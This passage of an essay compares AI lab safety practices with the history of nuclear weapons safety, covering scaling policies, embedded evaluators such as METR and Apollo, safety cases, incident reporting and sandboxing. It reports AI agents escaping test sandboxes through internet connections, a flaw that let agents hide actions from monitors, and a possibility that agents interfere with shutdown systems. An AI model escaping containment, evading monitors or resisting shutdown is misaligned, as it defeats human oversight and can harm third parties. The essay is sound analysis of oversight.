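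Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees its main safety policy, is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and in November the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a standard that a co-founder presumably could not meet. However, other executives are likely to listen to a co-founder, whereas Sandia's safety engineers were independent but had little power.

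Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful company that stops alone gives up influence without making the world safer. But when several companies are nearly level, none has a significant lead, so under this kind of rule none would have to pause when competition is fiercest. The later pauses show that a company can stop without a pledge, but they followed incidents that had become public or were likely to, and a pledge is most useful before anything has visibly gone wrong.

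### Limits fixed in advance

In 1968 Carl Walske set a limit of one in a million on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation, for each weapon in each accident. AI developers instead publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name capabilities a model might acquire and the protections each would require. They define most of these capability thresholds in words rather than numbers, and each developer judges whether its own model has crossed one.

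One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because models might then improve faster than anyone could make them safe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that this risk was low and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

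METR then got much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also wrote that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's work was speeding up, as KSL reported. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already, according to AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown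 Calls* (2026).

An early warning is of little use if the company and its reviewer can still disagree, nearly four months later, about whether it has been triggered. A numerical limit alone would not have settled the disagreement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so the estimate could not have shown whether Anthropic had passed a limit set at a doubling. Sandia's engineers likewise could not calculate in the 1970s whether the older weapons met Walske's number.

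In September 2026 OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in some countries have long required them for nuclear power and offshore oil. Under a safety case, work stops until someone shows that it is safe, whereas in the 1970s Sandia's engineers had to prove that old bombs were dangerous while the bombs stayed on alert.

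A safety case can include a numerical limit, but testing against one takes a lot of runs. Suppose a company wants no more than a 1 per cent chance that any of 1,200 agents breaks out during a test, and that the agents act independently. The permitted chance *p* for each agent follows from

1 − (1 − *p*)^1,200 = 0.01,

which gives *p* of about one in 119,000. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 360,000 runs without a breakout. A developer could do that many runs, but the result would not hold for agents that share what they learn, because they are not independent.

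Where tests cannot supply a number, a safety case depends on its reasoning. OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behavior in AI, to assess four claims of the kind such a case would contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
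3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way toward subversion, monitors could detect that reasoning.

Much of the evidence for the other claims depends on the last one, so it is not an independent backup. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use is weaker evidence, because the monitors might have missed an attempt. One false assumption could therefore weaken three claims at once, just as a shared assumption made four checks fail at Minot.

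A safety case is also a weak safeguard unless somebody can reject it. A nuclear regulator can refuse to let a reactor start, but no federal regulator in the United States has that power over a training run, so an AI company would both write its own safety case and decide whether it was good enough.

### Outside inspectors

After Minot, outside inspectors judged five Air Force nuclear units unsatisfactory but could not change the official grades, which failed only one.

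On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangement Anthropic made a month later. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organization's own terms.

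| Evaluator and company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can redact narrowly but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one risk report | Narrow scope. Needs approval to publish |
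| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months. Two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | What OpenAI's alignment tests miss | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

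OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team may talk freely only to staff on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that the industry has no standards for this work yet. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from its pledge.

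The restrictions on conversation may matter more than they seem to. Six people who each read 50 transcripts a day for 80 working days would read 24,000, or about one in 20,000 of the 481 million that Anthropic searched after its own incidents. Evaluators can use AI to search the rest, but they have to know what to look for, and a worried employee can tell them. In June, the staff on call were the ones who knew what OpenAI's agents were doing.

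In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell still preferred six to none, and wanted their number to grow as the models become more capable.

Redaction limits what the public can learn from outside assessments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. The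 argument is reasonable, and warhead designers could have made it too. But readers are left having to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR could describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed, which the Air Force never allowed its critics to do.

There is some evidence that outside inspection finds real faults. Using Anthropic's own data, METR contradicted the company on acceleration. In a trial review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every fault that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

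Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had described in January what such reviews usually miss. Most outside assessments relied on public information. When developers did give more access, they could influence the timing, the scope and what came out. Reviewers also tended to examine a model on its own, although harm can come from weak security, poor decisions or a model that never leaves the building. The paper proposes four levels of assurance:

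- Level 1 is the best of current practice, which the paper recommends as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 has auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization. The paper wants the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

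By that measure, the METR team at Anthropic is probably moving toward the second level, while most of OpenAI's assessors have assignments too narrow to reach it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems change. METR, for example, published its judgment of Anthropic's July models in November. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, but they also know better than most people how a company can steer one.

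The accord commits its signatories to using an outside auditor or evaluator, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new legal requirements. It names no common auditor and sets no test. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, but Brundage and colleagues had also called for oversight of auditors, by a body that could withdraw their accreditation, much like the one that oversees American financial auditors. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a federal task force, announced on 4 October, that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

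For now, AI companies choose their own inspectors. METR takes no payment but accepts free use of the models. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may give the state information that assessors invited by the company cannot get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued in November, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims, but a court can order a company to hand over documents, including the messages that OpenAI's assessors are not allowed to read.

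### Reporting near misses

The US military kept its longest list of nuclear mishaps secret, and it did not reach even two of Sandia's leading safety engineers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As enacted, most of its definition covers cases in which someone has already been hurt or a catastrophe has begun, so developers don't have to report most near misses. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it might have counted only under that category, if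 at all.

The act also protects staff who manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to their managers, the state attorney general or a federal agency, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, includes their account and says OpenAI disputed it. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to evaluators. If that is true, the dismissals did some damage whatever the reason for them, as Sergeant Kennedy's reprimand probably did among missile crews.

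OpenAI's rules for its assessors are a further obstacle. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This protects the company from rumor, but often the only record of a near miss is the memory of the people who saw it.

Aviation has a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response to the crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to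 NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

The nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Its inspectors include staff from rival utilities, and it circulates accounts of mishaps to every plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies had realized that another accident anywhere could close them all. The institute keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, which encourages candor but prevents the public from checking them. Nuclear power became safer in the decades that followed, but it also had better equipment and stronger regulators, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from sharing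 reports of mishaps.

AI companies have the beginnings of a system for sharing safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its own records, but OpenAI made that announcement only after a victim had gone public. The AI industry has no counterpart to NASA's reporting system that would let an engineer at any company report a worrying test without asking an employer's permission.

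Such a system would suit AI developers because they share suppliers and methods. If the first engineer to notice the open connection in Irregular's tests had shared a confidential note about it, the note would have helped Irregular's other customers just as United's warning would have helped TWA.

### Designs that stay safe when people err

The separate capsule and, in later weapons, the weak link could prevent an accidental nuclear explosion without anyone having to act. AI developers have no real equivalent of either. They cannot build in a component that reliably disables a model once it starts to act outside its task, or show from a model's construction how it will behave in untested conditions.

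AI developers' nearest equivalent to the capsule is to remove the connections a model would need to do harm. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it barred internet access. Like the capsule, this removes the hazard rather than only guarding it, but the resemblance is limited because the bar is made of software, which has faults of its own. OpenAI's testers had just found faults that let agents out. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Somebody had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but no version with the fix had come out.

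Physically cutting the internet connection would be a stronger safeguard, but it would make many tests less informative and much of the work impossible, because developers want agents that can use the internet. Weapon designers gave up the capsule for a similar reason.

A simpler protection would be for the test equipment to try to reach an outside address before each run, and not start if it succeeded. That would have prevented the break-ins in Anthropic's tests without relying on anyone's memory. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found a route after their test had started, so the equipment would also need to keep checking during the run and shut itself down if it found a connection. OpenAI reports that it improved its shutdown systems during the September pause. An automatic shutdown is closer to the arm/safe switch at Goldsboro than to the weak link, because it protects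 only if it operates correctly, and agents might learn to interfere with it.

### The case against copying

Every one of these safeguards has drawbacks, and some have a poor record in nuclear arsenals. After Minot, inspections became so frequent that units had no time to repair what the inspectors found. For outside evaluations, AI developers would rely on a few small organizations, most of them nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was, as always, money. If these organizations grow quickly to meet demand, some of their evaluators will be inexperienced, and the AI companies may hire away the best.

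False assurance could be worse than the expense. Minot's units usually did well in inspections before 2007. Brundage and colleagues support audits but fear they could become "a checkbox exercise". A company that has completed its safety case, hosted its evaluators and reported to its board committee will find it easier to go ahead with something dangerous, and investors and officials will allow it more readily. This is a good reason to publish the limits of an evaluation along with its findings, as Apollo and METR insisted on doing, but a weaker reason to have no evaluators, since companies reassured the public before they had any.

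The companies' main objection is delay. A rival could hardly have gained a lasting lead during OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. A safety case that took three months for every new model would be a greater problem, because the field replaces its models within months. A company that accepted this delay alone might fall behind, and the leading models would then come from a less careful developer. Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its pledge. Because the argument is against acting alone, Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to slow down together. Rivals would then need to be able to check on each other. The utilities managed this, but within one country and under a regulator that could close their plants.

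The objection applies least to the safeguards that take the least time. Checking whether a test has an internet connection takes seconds, and protecting an engineer who reports a near miss does not delay any work.
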